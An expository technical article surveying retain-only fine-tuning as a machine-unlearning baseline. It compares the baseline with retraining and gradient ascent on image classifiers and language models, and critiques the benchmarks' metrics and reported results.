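# Fine-tuning on retained data only as a baseline in machine unlearning benchmarks

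## Retain-only fine-tuning and the models it is compared with

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on some of its data. The simplest method is to keep training the model on everything except the unwanted data, in the hope that the influence of that data fades. Researchers mostly use this as a baseline, a point of comparison that takes little effort to run and that more sophisticated methods should beat. It has several names, the plainest of which is retain-only fine-tuning.

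Much of the demand for unlearning comes from the law. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, lets people demand the erasure of their personal data. Copyright holders have also gone to court. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, cites the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a private person with a single Wikipedia article who would rather a language model could not answer questions about them. Some researchers have a separate motive, safety, and want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

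Deleting unwanted files after training does not remove their influence from the model. Their influence is mixed into the weights with that of the rest of the training data, and nobody has a reliable way to trace it.

### What counts as success

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the first unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In the competition's scenario, a model has been trained to predict people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people then ask for their data to be removed. Their photographs are the forget set, the training data whose influence unlearning should remove. The retain set is everyone else's photographs, and the model should keep what it learned from them. The target model is the model before unlearning, trained on both sets.

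For large language models, the retain set is often only a stand-in for the remaining training data. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set when trying to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from two off-the-shelf models. WikiText is a tiny sample of what such models are trained on in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

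The standard of success is a fourth object, the retrained model: a reference model trained without the forget set, from a starting point that had never seen it. It cannot contain anything learned from the forget set, so a perfect unlearning method would produce a model that nobody could tell apart from it. Two training runs with different random seeds give slightly different weights, so the comparison has to be between distributions of models rather than between two particular ones. Triantafillou and colleagues write this as a pair of inequalities. For every set A of possible models,

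Pr[retrained model in A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in A] + δ

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. When ε and δ are both close to zero, no test can reliably tell which of the two procedures produced a given model.

A lower score on the forget set is not always better, because the retrained model can also get some of it right through general competence or luck. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods in *OpenUnlearning* and found that some forget so aggressively that they score far below the retrained model on the forget set, which greatly lowers their scores on privacy tests.

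The retrained model is the ideal, but training it is slow. Researchers do train it for small image classifiers, so that they have something to measure other methods against. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) reports that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled pictures, retraining took about 32 times as long as retain-only fine-tuning. A company that receives deletion requests every week cannot retrain its model for each one. The NeurIPS organisers cut off any method that needed more than roughly a fifth of the retraining time, and TOFU ties the permitted compute to the size of the forget set.

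For large language models, building a clean retain set is a bigger obstacle to retraining than cost. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out that it is hard to find every passage about a given person or topic in a web-sized corpus. Without a complete list of those passages, they cannot all be removed from the retraining data.

### The procedure and its loss

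Retain-only fine-tuning starts from the target model's weights and continues training on the retain set, without using the forget set. Each iteration draws a batch of retain examples, computes the ordinary training loss on it, and takes a gradient step that lowers the loss. Training stops after a fixed number of passes or when the compute budget runs out.

Comparing the loss of retain-only fine-tuning with those of two other standard methods shows what it lacks. Here *F* is the forget set, *R* is the retain set, *w* is the model's weights, and L(*S*, *w*) is the average training loss over a dataset *S*. In TOFU, which consists of questions and answers, the loss on one example is the average negative log-probability the model gives each token (word or piece of a word) of the correct answer, given the question and the answer so far. For an image classifier, it would be the usual classification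 loss on the label.

| Method | Quantity that training minimises |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −L(*F*, *w*) |
| Gradient difference | L(*R*, *w*) − L(*F*, *w*) |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | L(*R*, *w*) |

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, the reverse of normal training, which makes the correct answers less likely. It has no term to preserve the model's other capabilities, and the damage to them can be severe. Gradient difference adds a term that keeps the loss on the retain set low. Retain-only fine-tuning is gradient difference without the forget term.

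Dorna and colleagues weight the two terms, so that gradient difference minimises α·L(*R*, *w*) − γ·L(*F*, *w*). Setting γ to zero gives the baseline, up to a constant factor. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, weight forgetting by λ and retention by 1 − λ, and call the version without the forgetting loss RetainOnlyFT. Their forgetting loss acts on text that the model generates, so they have no forget set in the usual sense, but their retention loss is the same as the one above.

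### The hope behind it: catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning only on retained data can still change how a model behaves on the forget set, because neural networks trained on new data tend to get worse at what they learned earlier. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers in continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another, usually treat it as a nuisance, as do many people who work on unlearning. For example, *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) includes a retain-set loss to stop catastrophic forgetting from ruining the knowledge worth keeping. The retain-only baseline instead relies on catastrophic forgetting to remove what the model learned from the forget set. *Deep Contrastive Unlearning for Language Models* (2025) describes its "Fine-tune" baseline this way, as do Triantafillou and colleagues with theirs.

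Forgetting of this kind does happen, but the trainer can't choose what the model forgets. Sasaki and colleagues trained four small chat models on medical instructions alone. All four then gave harmful replies to a larger share of plainly harmful questions than before. The share rose from 4.6% to 18.9% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on one of the two question sets. Most likely, the extra training weakened the models' tendency to refuse but left intact whatever harmful knowledge they had.

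The idea may also not carry over at all, because catastrophic forgetting is a finding about training on *new* data. When the retain set is the rest of the original training data, the model has already learned it. Ding and colleagues prove that the baseline forgets nothing in a simple linear model, and they note that this is in tension with expectations from continual learning.

### Two models that are easy to confuse

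Retraining and retain-only fine-tuning both train on the retain set and leave out the forget set, but fine-tuning starts from the original model, which has already been trained on the forget set.

| Model | Starting weights | Training data from there | Ever saw the forget set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Random, or a base model | Retain set and forget set | Yes |
| Retrained model | Random, or a base model that never saw the forget set | Retain set | No |
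| Retain-only fine-tuned model | The target model | Retain set | Yes, before fine-tuning began |

Ding and colleagues describe the difference for a linear model with more weights than data points, where many settings of the weights fit the retained data perfectly. Retraining leads to the smallest of these settings, and fine-tuning leads to the one nearest to the target model. Both models therefore get the same perfect score on the retain set, even though their weights differ.

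Older papers distinguish the two with plain labels. *Unlearn What You Want to Forget* (2023), for example, lists "Re-train", from scratch, and "Fine-tune", from the original model, as separate baselines. The terms become confusing with TOFU, whose reference is a "retain model", which Maini and colleagues define as "a model finetuned with retain data only". Out of context, that phrase seems to describe the fine-tuning baseline, but it refers to the retrained model.

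TOFU's facts concern invented authors, so an ordinary pretrained model has no information about them. Maini and colleagues fine-tune such a model on all the invented authors to get the target model. To get the reference model, they fine-tune the original pretrained model on the retained authors alone. The reference counts as a retrained model because it was never trained on the forgotten authors, even though it wasn't trained from random weights. Maini and colleagues make the same point and call it the parallel of the "retrained" models in the NeurIPS competition.

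This method works only for injected knowledge, which a benchmark first teaches the model by fine-tuning so that there is something definite to remove. *FIT to Forget* (2026) takes the same approach and confirms that the base model scores low on both the forget and retain examples before any fine-tuning, so it had not already learned either set. For pretrained knowledge, which the model learned from its original corpus, there is usually no earlier version without that knowledge to start from.

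Yuan and colleagues tested TOFU's reference model on authors absent from its training data and measured the overlap between its answers and the true ones with ROUGE, a score from 0 to 1 that counts matching words. The average was 0.41. The model made up plausible biographies in the right format (GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed the answers to 74% of the questions as hallucinations), and a made-up answer to a question about an author's parents shares many words with the real one. A retain-only fine-tuned model that scored 0.41 would therefore have matched the reference on this measure, so its score should be compared with 0.41 rather than zero.

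### What the baseline measures

Retain-only fine-tuning works as a control. Nearly every serious unlearning method includes some training on retained data, to protect the model's general abilities or repair them afterwards. Most of the leading entries in the NeurIPS competition had an erasing phase and a repair phase, and the repair was usually plain training on the retain set. Triantafillou and colleagues note that this repair also erases indirectly. Running it alone shows how much forgetting comes from further training and how much must come from the erasing step.

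Retain-only fine-tuning can also raise the forget score. If the retain set overlaps in content with the forget set, training on it may teach some of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that this can happen even to a model that has never seen the forget set, so a rise in the score is not necessarily noise.

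Many papers include something like the baseline without naming it. Researchers often run ablations, in which they switch off one part of a method to see what it contributes, and the run with the forget weight set to zero is close to retain-only fine-tuning. For example, Ling and colleagues' method lowers the chat model Zephyr-7B's score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from about 64% to 29%. With the forget weight at zero, the score is 64.7%, compared with 63.7% for the untouched model.

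That result is weaker evidence than it seems that training on retained data removes nothing. The method's retain term penalises any change in the model's internal activations on retained text, measured against a frozen copy of the original, rather than using the ordinary next-token loss. At the first step the model and the copy are identical, so the penalty and its gradient are both zero and the weights don't move. An ablation that keeps only this term will therefore leave the target knowledge in place almost by construction. The same is true of methods whose retain term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original, which Ren and colleagues list as one of the two usual choices. Only rows that use the ordinary training loss test retain-only fine-tuning proper.

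The distinction between the two models also matters outside the benchmarks. Developers who want a language model without knowledge of a topic such as hazardous biology can filter from the start, removing text on that topic from the corpus before they train a model from random weights. This produces a retrained model. The Deep Ignorance models were made this way, and Ling and colleagues use one of them as a retrained reference. Developers can also use filtered continuation, which takes less compute. They continue pretraining an existing model on a corpus without the topic. This has the form of retain-only fine-tuning, though usually with far more text, much of which the model may never have seen.

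The first question is how much of the target knowledge retain-only fine-tuning removes when researchers run it with the ordinary loss and compare the resulting model with a properly retrained one. The second is whether that result is a good indication of what filtered continuation would do.

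## Image classifiers, where the baseline was first tested

Image classifiers are small enough to retrain many times, so researchers could compare retain-only fine-tuning with retraining from scratch early on. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) proposed adding noise to a network's weights to destroy what it had learned from the forget set. They compared this with four simpler methods that might cause some forgetting. One was fine-tuning on the retain set with a slightly raised learning rate, which moved the weights further at each step and gave the network more chance to forget.

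Golatkar and colleagues tested networks that classified either the small pictures of CIFAR-10 or the faces of ten celebrities, a set they called Lacuna-10. On each dataset, they tried to remove one whole class and, in a separate test, only 100 pictures from a class. The fine-tuned network misclassified 10% of the CIFAR-10 class they tried to remove, while a retrained network misclassified all of it. In the other three tests, the fine-tuned network made no mistakes on the forget set. They concluded that catastrophic forgetting was not the right way to remove chosen data.

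Retain-only fine-tuning did badly on forget-set error, even though that is a lenient test. Another simple method from the same paper guarantees 100% error on the forget set by deleting the network's output for the removed class, and it leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

Later papers kept fine-tuning as a baseline. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, listed it with gradient ascent and two other approximate methods. The organisers of the 2023 NeurIPS competition gave it to entrants as starter code. Ding and colleagues treated fine-tuning's failure as a known result and tried to explain it with their theorem about linear models.

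### Removing a whole class

Ding and colleagues also measured the failure on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network. They report "unlearning accuracy", the share of the forget set that the model gets wrong. For a removed class, the retrained model scores 100%, because it has never seen that class and never predicts it. The fine-tuned model scored 8.36%, so it still recognised about 92% of the removed class. Its accuracy was close to the retrained model's on the retain set (99.9% against 100%) and on test images (94.4% against 94.8%).

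They also ran a membership inference attack, which uses a model's confidence to guess whether an image was in its training data. The attack classed every removed image as unseen when they ran it on the retrained model, but only 41% of them when they ran it on the fine-tuned one. (The table in the paper's introduction has this figure and the retained accuracy in each other's columns. The main results table has them the right way round, and a model with 94% test accuracy could hardly get only 41% of its own training images right.)

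The size of the failure depends on the set-up. With the same network and dataset, Jia and colleagues got an average of 22.5%, with a standard deviation of 8 points, after ten passes over the retain set at a learning rate of 0.01. In their other class-removal tests, the baseline scored from 8.6% for a Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image network, to 83% for the much smaller ResNet-20, while retraining scored 100%.

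### Removing random images

Researchers often remove a random selection of images instead, which is closer to what happens when unconnected people ask for deletion. The baseline then looks far better. Ding and colleagues ran both tests on CIFAR-10:

| What they removed | Error of retrained model on it | Error of fine-tuned model on it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole class | 100% | 8.36% | 91.64 points |
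| Random images | 5.80% | 0.18% | 5.62 points |

The retrained model had not seen the random images either, but it had learned the same ten classes from the remaining pictures, so it still classified 94% of them correctly. This left little room for a gap between it and the fine-tuned model. If the target model started with almost no errors on the forget set, fine-tuning covered about 8% of the distance to the retrained model for the whole class and about 3% for the random images. The smaller gap for the random images therefore doesn't mean fine-tuning caused more forgetting.

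The same failure is easy to see on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and is harder to generalise on. The retrained model misclassified 24.75% of the randomly chosen images that were removed, while the fine-tuned model misclassified only 0.11%.

Comparing removed images with test images is more informative than looking at the gap alone. A model that has forgotten a random set of images should do about as well on them as on images it was not trained on. The retrained CIFAR-10 model has an error of 5.8% on the removed images and 5.7% on the test set. The fine-tuned model has an error of 0.18% on the removed images and 5.75% on the test set, so it still performs on the removed images as it would on training data.

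This comparison also helps explain why fine-tuning seemed to do well when Jia and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning had damaged the model in general, leaving it with 96.6% accuracy on the retain set and a test error of 9.9%, against 5.6% for the retrained model. The fine-tuned model misclassified 6.8% of the removed images, slightly more than the retrained model's 5.4%, but it was still noticeably better on them than on unseen images. On CIFAR-100, their baseline got only 0.8% of the removed images wrong, compared with 24.8% for retraining.

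In *Machine Unlearning Through Fine-Grained Model Parameters Perturbation*, Zuo, Tang and colleagues (2024) slightly alter the removed images in the random-removal setting to make it easier to tell whether a model retains information about them.

### Fine-tuning or resetting only the last layers

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, introduced two variants of the baseline that freeze all but the last *k* layers of an image network. The early layers are frozen because they mostly detect generic features and take the most compute to train, while the later layers are more specific to the dataset.

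CF-*k*, short for catastrophically forgetting the last *k* layers, continues training those layers on the retain set from their current weights. EU-*k*, short for exact unlearning, resets those layers to random values, then trains them on the retain set with the original training procedure. If *k* covers the whole network, CF-*k* is ordinary retain-only fine-tuning and EU-*k* is full retraining. Comparing them at the same *k* shows the effect of starting from weights that have already learned the forget set.

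Goel and colleagues first removed one class from a five-class subset of CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-20. They counted how often each model still assigned images of the removed class to that class, so lower is better here:

| Model | Removed training images | Unseen images of the class | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 98.0% | 97.3% | – |
| CF-1 | 18.3% | 12.3% | 4.4 |
| CF-10 | 15.6% | 9.3% | 5.2 |
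| EU-1 | 9.6% | 4.3% | 9.4 |
| EU-10 | 2.0% | 0.0% | 10.8 |
| Retrained model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.3 |

Fine-tuning removed far more in Goel and colleagues' test than in Ding and colleagues'. The small network is one likely reason, since Jia and colleagues' baseline also removed the most on the ResNet-20. Another may be that Goel and colleagues fine-tuned with the original training procedure, which probably changes the weights more than gentle fine-tuning does. Resetting the layers still removed more than fine-tuning them, but took about twice as much compute.

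These scores also make the variants look more thorough than they are. A network can stop predicting a class because its last layer has changed, even if the earlier layers still carry information about that class. To detect this, Goel and colleagues designed the interclass confusion test, in which they swap the labels of some training images from two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They train the target model on the whole dataset, including the mislabelled images, and then use those images as the forget set. If unlearning works, the model should stop confusing cats with dogs, on both new images and the mislabelled ones.

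In a 110-layer network, resetting and retraining only the last layer matched full retraining on the class-removal test. On the confusion test, the same model still showed much of the confusion, though results improved gradually as *k* rose. The frozen layers had evidently kept information from the forget set. CF-*k* did almost as well as EU-*k* on the confusion test, in about half the time.

That is one of the better results for fine-tuning, but the test favours it because the retain set still contains correctly labelled cats and dogs, so training on it directly corrects the mistake. When a whole class is removed, the retain set has no images of that class, so nothing in it contradicts what the model learned about the class.

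Others had less success with the variants. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), which introduced the competing method SCRUB, reported that CF-*k* left the error on the forget set at 0.0% on both CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10. Zuo and colleagues found that changing only the last five or ten layers, by either method, left accuracy on the removed data much higher than other unlearning methods did. Their finding is weaker evidence because they removed random images, which a retrained model would also classify accurately.

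Goel and colleagues found that the same unlearning procedure removed more of the confusion from models trained with early stopping and CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another. Both techniques discourage a network from memorising individual images.

### Pruning the network first

Jia and colleagues found that the baseline forgets much more if they prune the network first, meaning that they set most of its weights to zero. Their default method removes the weights with the smallest absolute values in a single step. With 95% of the weights gone, fine-tuning on the retain set raised the error on a removed CIFAR-10 class from 22.5% to 73.6%, and test accuracy stayed at 94.3%. Pruning helped in every class-removal setting where they tried it, though by very different amounts:

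| Network and dataset | Error on removed class, full network | Error on removed class, pruned network | Share of weights pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 22.5% | 73.6% | 95% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN (house numbers) | 11.5% | 51.9% | 95% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 46.4% | 95% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 28.0% | 34.9% | 95% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 49.8% | 57.8% | 95% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 63.6% | 74.7% | 83% |
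| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 83.1% | 91.7% | 90% |

The ImageNet figures are high partly because the task is harder. The fine-tuned full network also misclassified about 28% of the retained images, so forgetting doesn't account for all of its 63.6% error on the removed class.

Their theoretical argument for pruning is a bound on how far an unlearned model's weights can end up from those of a retrained model:

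error = O(η² · t · ‖m ⊙ (θₜ − θ₀)‖ · σ(m))

Here η is the learning rate, t is the number of training steps, and θₜ − θ₀ is how far training moved the weights from their starting values. The mask m is 1 for each weight that survives pruning and 0 for the rest, and σ(m) measures how sharply the loss curves along the surviving weights. Pruning more weights removes terms from the distance, so the bound shrinks. However, the proof covers only gradient ascent on a single example, so the support for retain-only fine-tuning comes from the experiments.

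Fine-tuning may fail to erase the removed class because a large network can fit the retained images without changing many of its weights, and those weights can go on storing the class. A pruned network has fewer spare weights, so training on the retain set changes more of what it had learned. Ding and colleagues interpret the result similarly, as a crude form of the masking they propose.

Two further experiments by Jia and colleagues help to narrow down the cause. In the first, they planted a backdoor, a small image patch that makes the network give a wrong label chosen by an attacker. Pruning alone left the backdoor fully effective. Fine-tuning on clean data weakened it, most of all after they had pruned about 90% of the weights. The second experiment compared ways of choosing which weights to keep, and it shows that this choice matters as well as the number removed. A slower method that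 prunes and retrains in repeated rounds gave the most accurate networks but didn't help with unlearning. They attribute this to the method's heavy reliance on the training data, including the forget set, when it selects weights.

They also developed a version that needs no separate pruning step. In the notation used earlier for the loss functions, it minimises

L(*R*, *w*) + γ‖*w*‖₁

where ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and γ, which here is unrelated to the forget weight of the same name, sets how strongly training pushes them towards zero. The loss still has no term for the forget set. On CIFAR-10, this raised the error on the removed class to 100%, at a cost of about 1.4 points of test accuracy compared with retraining, and it took no longer than ordinary fine-tuning. Training on retained data can therefore make a classifier stop recognising a class, if something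 else in the loss wears down the weights that training would otherwise leave alone. The method isn't entirely blind to the forget set, though, because they chose γ partly by looking at the error on it.

### The NeurIPS competition

The competition drew 1,121 teams and tested the plain baseline against many more alternatives. The organisers later compared the baseline with seven of the leading entries and several published methods. The target model was the age predictor described earlier, a ResNet-18 that classified images into ten age groups. The forget set held about 2% of the training images, and no person had images in both the forget set and the retain set.

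Triantafillou and colleagues scored forgetting one photograph at a time. They ran each method hundreds of times, retrained hundreds of models, and recorded each model's confidence in the correct age group for the photograph. Their attack looked for the cut-off values that best separated the unlearned models from the retrained ones, and they used its error rates to estimate ε, the measure of distinguishability in their definition of unlearning. A photograph's points halved with each 0.5 increase in ε, and the forgetting score was the average number of points over the forget set.

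The baseline had the lowest forgetting score of all the methods compared. It classified 93.6% of the forget set correctly, against 85.6% for the retrained models. The fine-tuning was mild, with one pass over the retain set at a learning rate of 0.001. Jia and colleagues used ten passes at 0.01 for class removal on CIFAR-10. The time limit would have allowed roughly six passes, so a better-tuned baseline might have done somewhat better.

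Scoring each photograph separately also exposed a weakness in the usual comparison of average accuracy. Several methods differed from the retrained models by similar amounts in accuracy but had very different forgetting scores. A method can match the retrained models' average accuracy while producing a model that is too confident about some people's photographs and not confident enough about others'.

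Some of the best entries resembled the modified baselines from earlier papers. One reset some weights, chosen by the size of their gradients, and then fine-tuned on the retain set, much as EU-*k* does with whole layers. Another pruned 99% of the weights before training on the retain set. It had the best forgetting score, but its score also fell the most when the organisers adjusted for accuracy on the retained and test images.

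## Three language models fine-tuned on BookCorpus

An image classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a language model writes free text, so researchers have to choose how to judge whether it has forgotten something. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) reports one of the first unlearning experiments on language models and gives retain-only fine-tuning its own row in the results for each of its three main tasks. The baseline's scores depend heavily on how the paper measures forgetting.

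The three tasks were to stop models from reproducing a Harry Potter book, giving harmful answers, and repeating false answers to misleading questions. Each task used the same three models: two small open OPT models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The experiments did not use the chat version of Llama 2 because its developers had already trained it to behave well.

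For the baseline, each model was trained for 2,000 small batches on BookCorpus, a collection of novels used as a stand-in for the "remaining data". BookCorpus was part of OPT's original training data, but the paper doesn't say whether Llama 2 was also trained on it.

The main method compared with this baseline was gradient ascent, run for 1,000 batches. This version has an extra term that penalises changes in the model's predictions on ordinary text, so it is closer to gradient difference than to pure gradient ascent. Adding a third term, which trains the model to give unrelated answers to the unwanted prompts, produced similar results.

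Only the Harry Potter task has a forget set in the usual sense, because the models were first trained on the book. In the other two tasks, the models may never have been trained on the unwanted answers, and the aim was to remove a tendency to give such answers rather than the influence of particular data.

### Copied text from Harry Potter

Yao and colleagues fine-tuned each model on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* to make the target models, then set aside part of the book as the forget set. To test for copying, they gave a model about 200 characters from the book and compared the next 200 characters it wrote with the real text. They measured the overlap with BLEU, a score based on the short word sequences that two texts share, and counted a continuation as a leak if its score passed a threshold. These are the leak rates on 100 prompts from the forget set:

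| Model | Target model | After retain-only fine-tuning | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 15% | 78% | 0% |
| OPT-2.7B | 74% | 80% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 81% | 81% | 0% |

The baseline didn't lower the leak rate of any model. With only 100 prompts, OPT-2.7B's rise from 74% to 80% could be chance, and Yao and colleagues ran no statistical tests because of the cost. On 100 prompts from the rest of the book, the rate rose from 70% to 71% for OPT-2.7B and stayed at 81% for Llama 2.

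A footnote by Yao and colleagues attributes OPT-1.3B's jump from 15% to 78% to longer output, which is a better explanation than the model having learned Harry Potter from other novels. OPT-1.3B was a poor model, and even after training on the book it mostly continued the prompts with a few unrelated words. Fine-tuning on BookCorpus made it better at continuing a story, so it wrote longer, invented passages about Harry. For one prompt, the target model wrote only "the trees", while the fine-tuned model wrote several sentences about Harry on a warm, beautiful day. Longer passages share more phrases with the real text, and BLEU also penalises very short ones, so more of the continuations passed the threshold.

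Yao and colleagues also set a very low threshold, a tenth of the average BLEU score over 100,000 random sentences from the book. The leak rate seems to measure mostly whether a model writes fluent prose in the style of the book, so an 81% leak rate doesn't mean that Llama 2 recited the book four times out of five. In one of its printed continuations, Dudley Dursley shouts for hamburgers and pork chops, while in the book he is complaining about losing his second bedroom. Later tests with the MUSE benchmark's Harry Potter model, such as those in *From Domains to Instances* (2026), score word-for-word copying and knowledge of the content separately.

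The printed samples are better evidence that the baseline changed little. For the two larger models, Yao and colleagues print twelve Harry Potter continuations from before and after fine-tuning. The printed text is the same before and after in eight of them, and in all six continuations of ordinary BookCorpus passages.

One reason is that the fine-tuning was very light. Its learning rate was 0.000002, a tenth of the rate for the OPT models in the other two tasks and a hundredth of the rate for Llama 2. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 used a learning rate a hundred times higher than the baseline's, so the contrast between 81% and 0% partly reflects the difference in learning rates.

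The comparison is fairer for OPT-2.7B, because both methods used the same learning rate and batch size, and gradient ascent ran for half as many batches as fine-tuning. Gradient ascent still reduced the leak rate to 0%, while fine-tuning left the amount of copying unchanged. A small amount of training was enough to change the model's behaviour on the book when the loss was computed on the book itself.

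### Answers to harmful questions

The baseline seems to do much better on harmful answers, at least for the OPT models. The forget set here contained harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training. Yao and colleagues tested each model on 200 of these questions and used a moderation model to flag harmful answers.

They also measured two aspects of answer quality, diversity and utility. Diversity is the share of distinct tokens in the answers to the harmful questions. Utility is a reward model's score for answers to 200 ordinary factual questions from TruthfulQA. Utility scores closer to zero are better.

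| Model | Version | Harmful answers | Diversity | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Target | 47% | 0.79 | −3.60 |
| | Retain-only fine-tuned | 34.5% | 0.58 | −5.26 |
| | Gradient ascent | 1% | 0.12 | −3.84 |
| OPT-2.7B | Target | 52.5% | 0.82 | −3.61 |
| | Retain-only fine-tuned | 15% | 0.57 | −5.41 |
| | Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 0.21 | −3.28 |
| Llama 2 7B | Target | 54% | 0.36 | −3.34 |
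| | Retain-only fine-tuned | 51% | 0.39 | −2.94 |
| | Gradient ascent | 2% | 0.95 | −4.25 |

Llama 2's drop from 54% to 51% could be due to chance, and its rate rose by one percentage point on 200 similar questions from outside the forget set. The OPT models' drops are too large to attribute to chance, especially OPT-2.7B's, from 52.5% to 15%. Both OPT models also improved on the questions outside the forget set, to 34.5% and 16%.

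However, both OPT models got much worse at answering ordinary questions, and their answers to harmful questions became more repetitive. The printed samples show that the models had largely stopped answering questions and started writing fiction. When asked whom to steal money from, the fine-tuned OPT-1.3B wrote a line of dialogue about a powerful sorceress called Ursula. It also responded to harmless questions with fiction. When asked who lives at 4 Privet Drive in real life, it named a lord who commands the lands under the iron throne. OPT-2.7B often produced fragments of dialogue unrelated to the question.

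Some of the fiction stayed on the harmful topic. When asked how to spy on a girlfriend, the original OPT-1.3B suggested a webcam and spy apps, while the fine-tuned model replied in the voice of a character who had been spying on her for years. The moderation model may well have scored this reply as less harmful because it contains no instructions, but the reply is little evidence that the fine-tuned model had forgotten about spying.

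Fine-tuning therefore seems to have degraded the OPT models generally. If it had removed only their tendency to give harmful answers, their answers to ordinary questions should have stayed about as good as before. Yao and colleagues didn't try to bring back the question-and-answer style, for example by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, so it is unclear whether the models could still have given the harmful answers.

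The harmful rate is not very informative by itself. They also fine-tuned OPT-1.3B on good answers from the safety dataset, and it then gave harmful answers to 34% of the questions, almost the same as the 34.5% after BookCorpus. But its diversity was 0.80 and its utility −2.92, both better than the original model's, and it answered questions, while the model fine-tuned on BookCorpus mostly wrote bits of novels.

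The choice of training data probably explains much of the damage. Yao and colleagues found in their early experiments with gradient ascent that the ordinary data should have the same format as the unwanted data, or the model may learn to respond to the format alone. They followed this rule for gradient ascent, using TruthfulQA questions as the ordinary data, but they trained the baseline on novels. For OPT-2.7B, they also trained the baseline with ten times the learning rate of gradient ascent and for twice as many batches.

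A follow-up paper, *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024), tested OPT-2.7B and two sizes of Llama 2 on harmful questions from the same dataset. Its baseline was trained on more suitable non-harmful data, TruthfulQA. This baseline gave the best responses to normal prompts of all the baselines, but it was often the worst at reducing harmful answers. This fits the idea that BookCorpus made the OPT models less harmful mainly by making them worse at answering questions.

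The OPT models already gave harmful answers to about half of the harmful questions before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore could not weaken their tendency to refuse by much, unlike that of the chat models that became more harmful in Sasaki and colleagues' test.

### False answers to misleading questions

For the third task, Yao and colleagues used HaluEval, a collection of misleading questions that each come with a correct answer and a false one. They counted a model's answer as a hallucination if it was at least 10% more similar to the false answer than to the correct one. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare texts by meaning rather than exact wording.

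| Model | Target model | After retain-only fine-tuning | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 58.5% | 48% | 11% |
| OPT-2.7B | 60% | 48% | 10.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.5% | 48% | 13% |

With the same fine-tuning settings as for harmful answers, the results followed the same pattern. Llama 2 barely changed. The OPT models gave fewer hallucinated answers, but their utility fell from about −3.6 to −5.7, and their diversity from about 0.85 to 0.6 or less.

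Another problem is that the hallucination rate probably counts a lot of irrelevant text as a match for the false answer. Almost all of the printed answers from the fine-tuned OPT models are irrelevant dialogue, yet 48% of the models' answers still counted as hallucinations. For example, when asked which music venue was part of the Northern Soul movement, OPT-1.3B wrote about people laughing and interrupting each other. A fall of ten or twelve points on this measure is therefore weak evidence that the models had lost any false beliefs, and it doesn't mean that they had learned the right answers.

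### What gradient ascent's victory is worth

Gradient ascent beat the baseline on every model in all three tasks, mostly by producing nonsense. After gradient ascent, OPT-1.3B continued passages from the book by repeating the word "Harry", and the two larger models produced only blank space. On harmful questions, Llama 2 often repeated the same few letters. Yet its diversity score of 0.95 was the highest in the table, which is a reason to trust the printed samples more than that score.

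Yao and colleagues count nonsense output as a success. Their method uses only examples of bad answers, so it has no information about what a good answer would look like, and they think a blank is better than a harmful or false reply. They say they are not trying to match a retrained model, which was the standard for image classifiers. Gradient ascent would fail that standard too, because a model that had never been trained on *Harry Potter* would still continue a passage with some kind of story, and anyone could tell it apart from one that produces blank space.

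(Another footnote to the Harry Potter task seems to have its rule backwards. As worded, it counts any output that is mostly one repeated character as a leak, which would have given gradient ascent a leak rate near 100% rather than 0%.)

Gradient ascent kept the OPT models' answers to ordinary questions close to their original quality, while the baseline did not. But the comparison favours gradient ascent, because its extra term trained on TruthfulQA, the source of those questions, while the baseline trained on novels. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient ascent as severely unstable and often very damaging to the model's other abilities.

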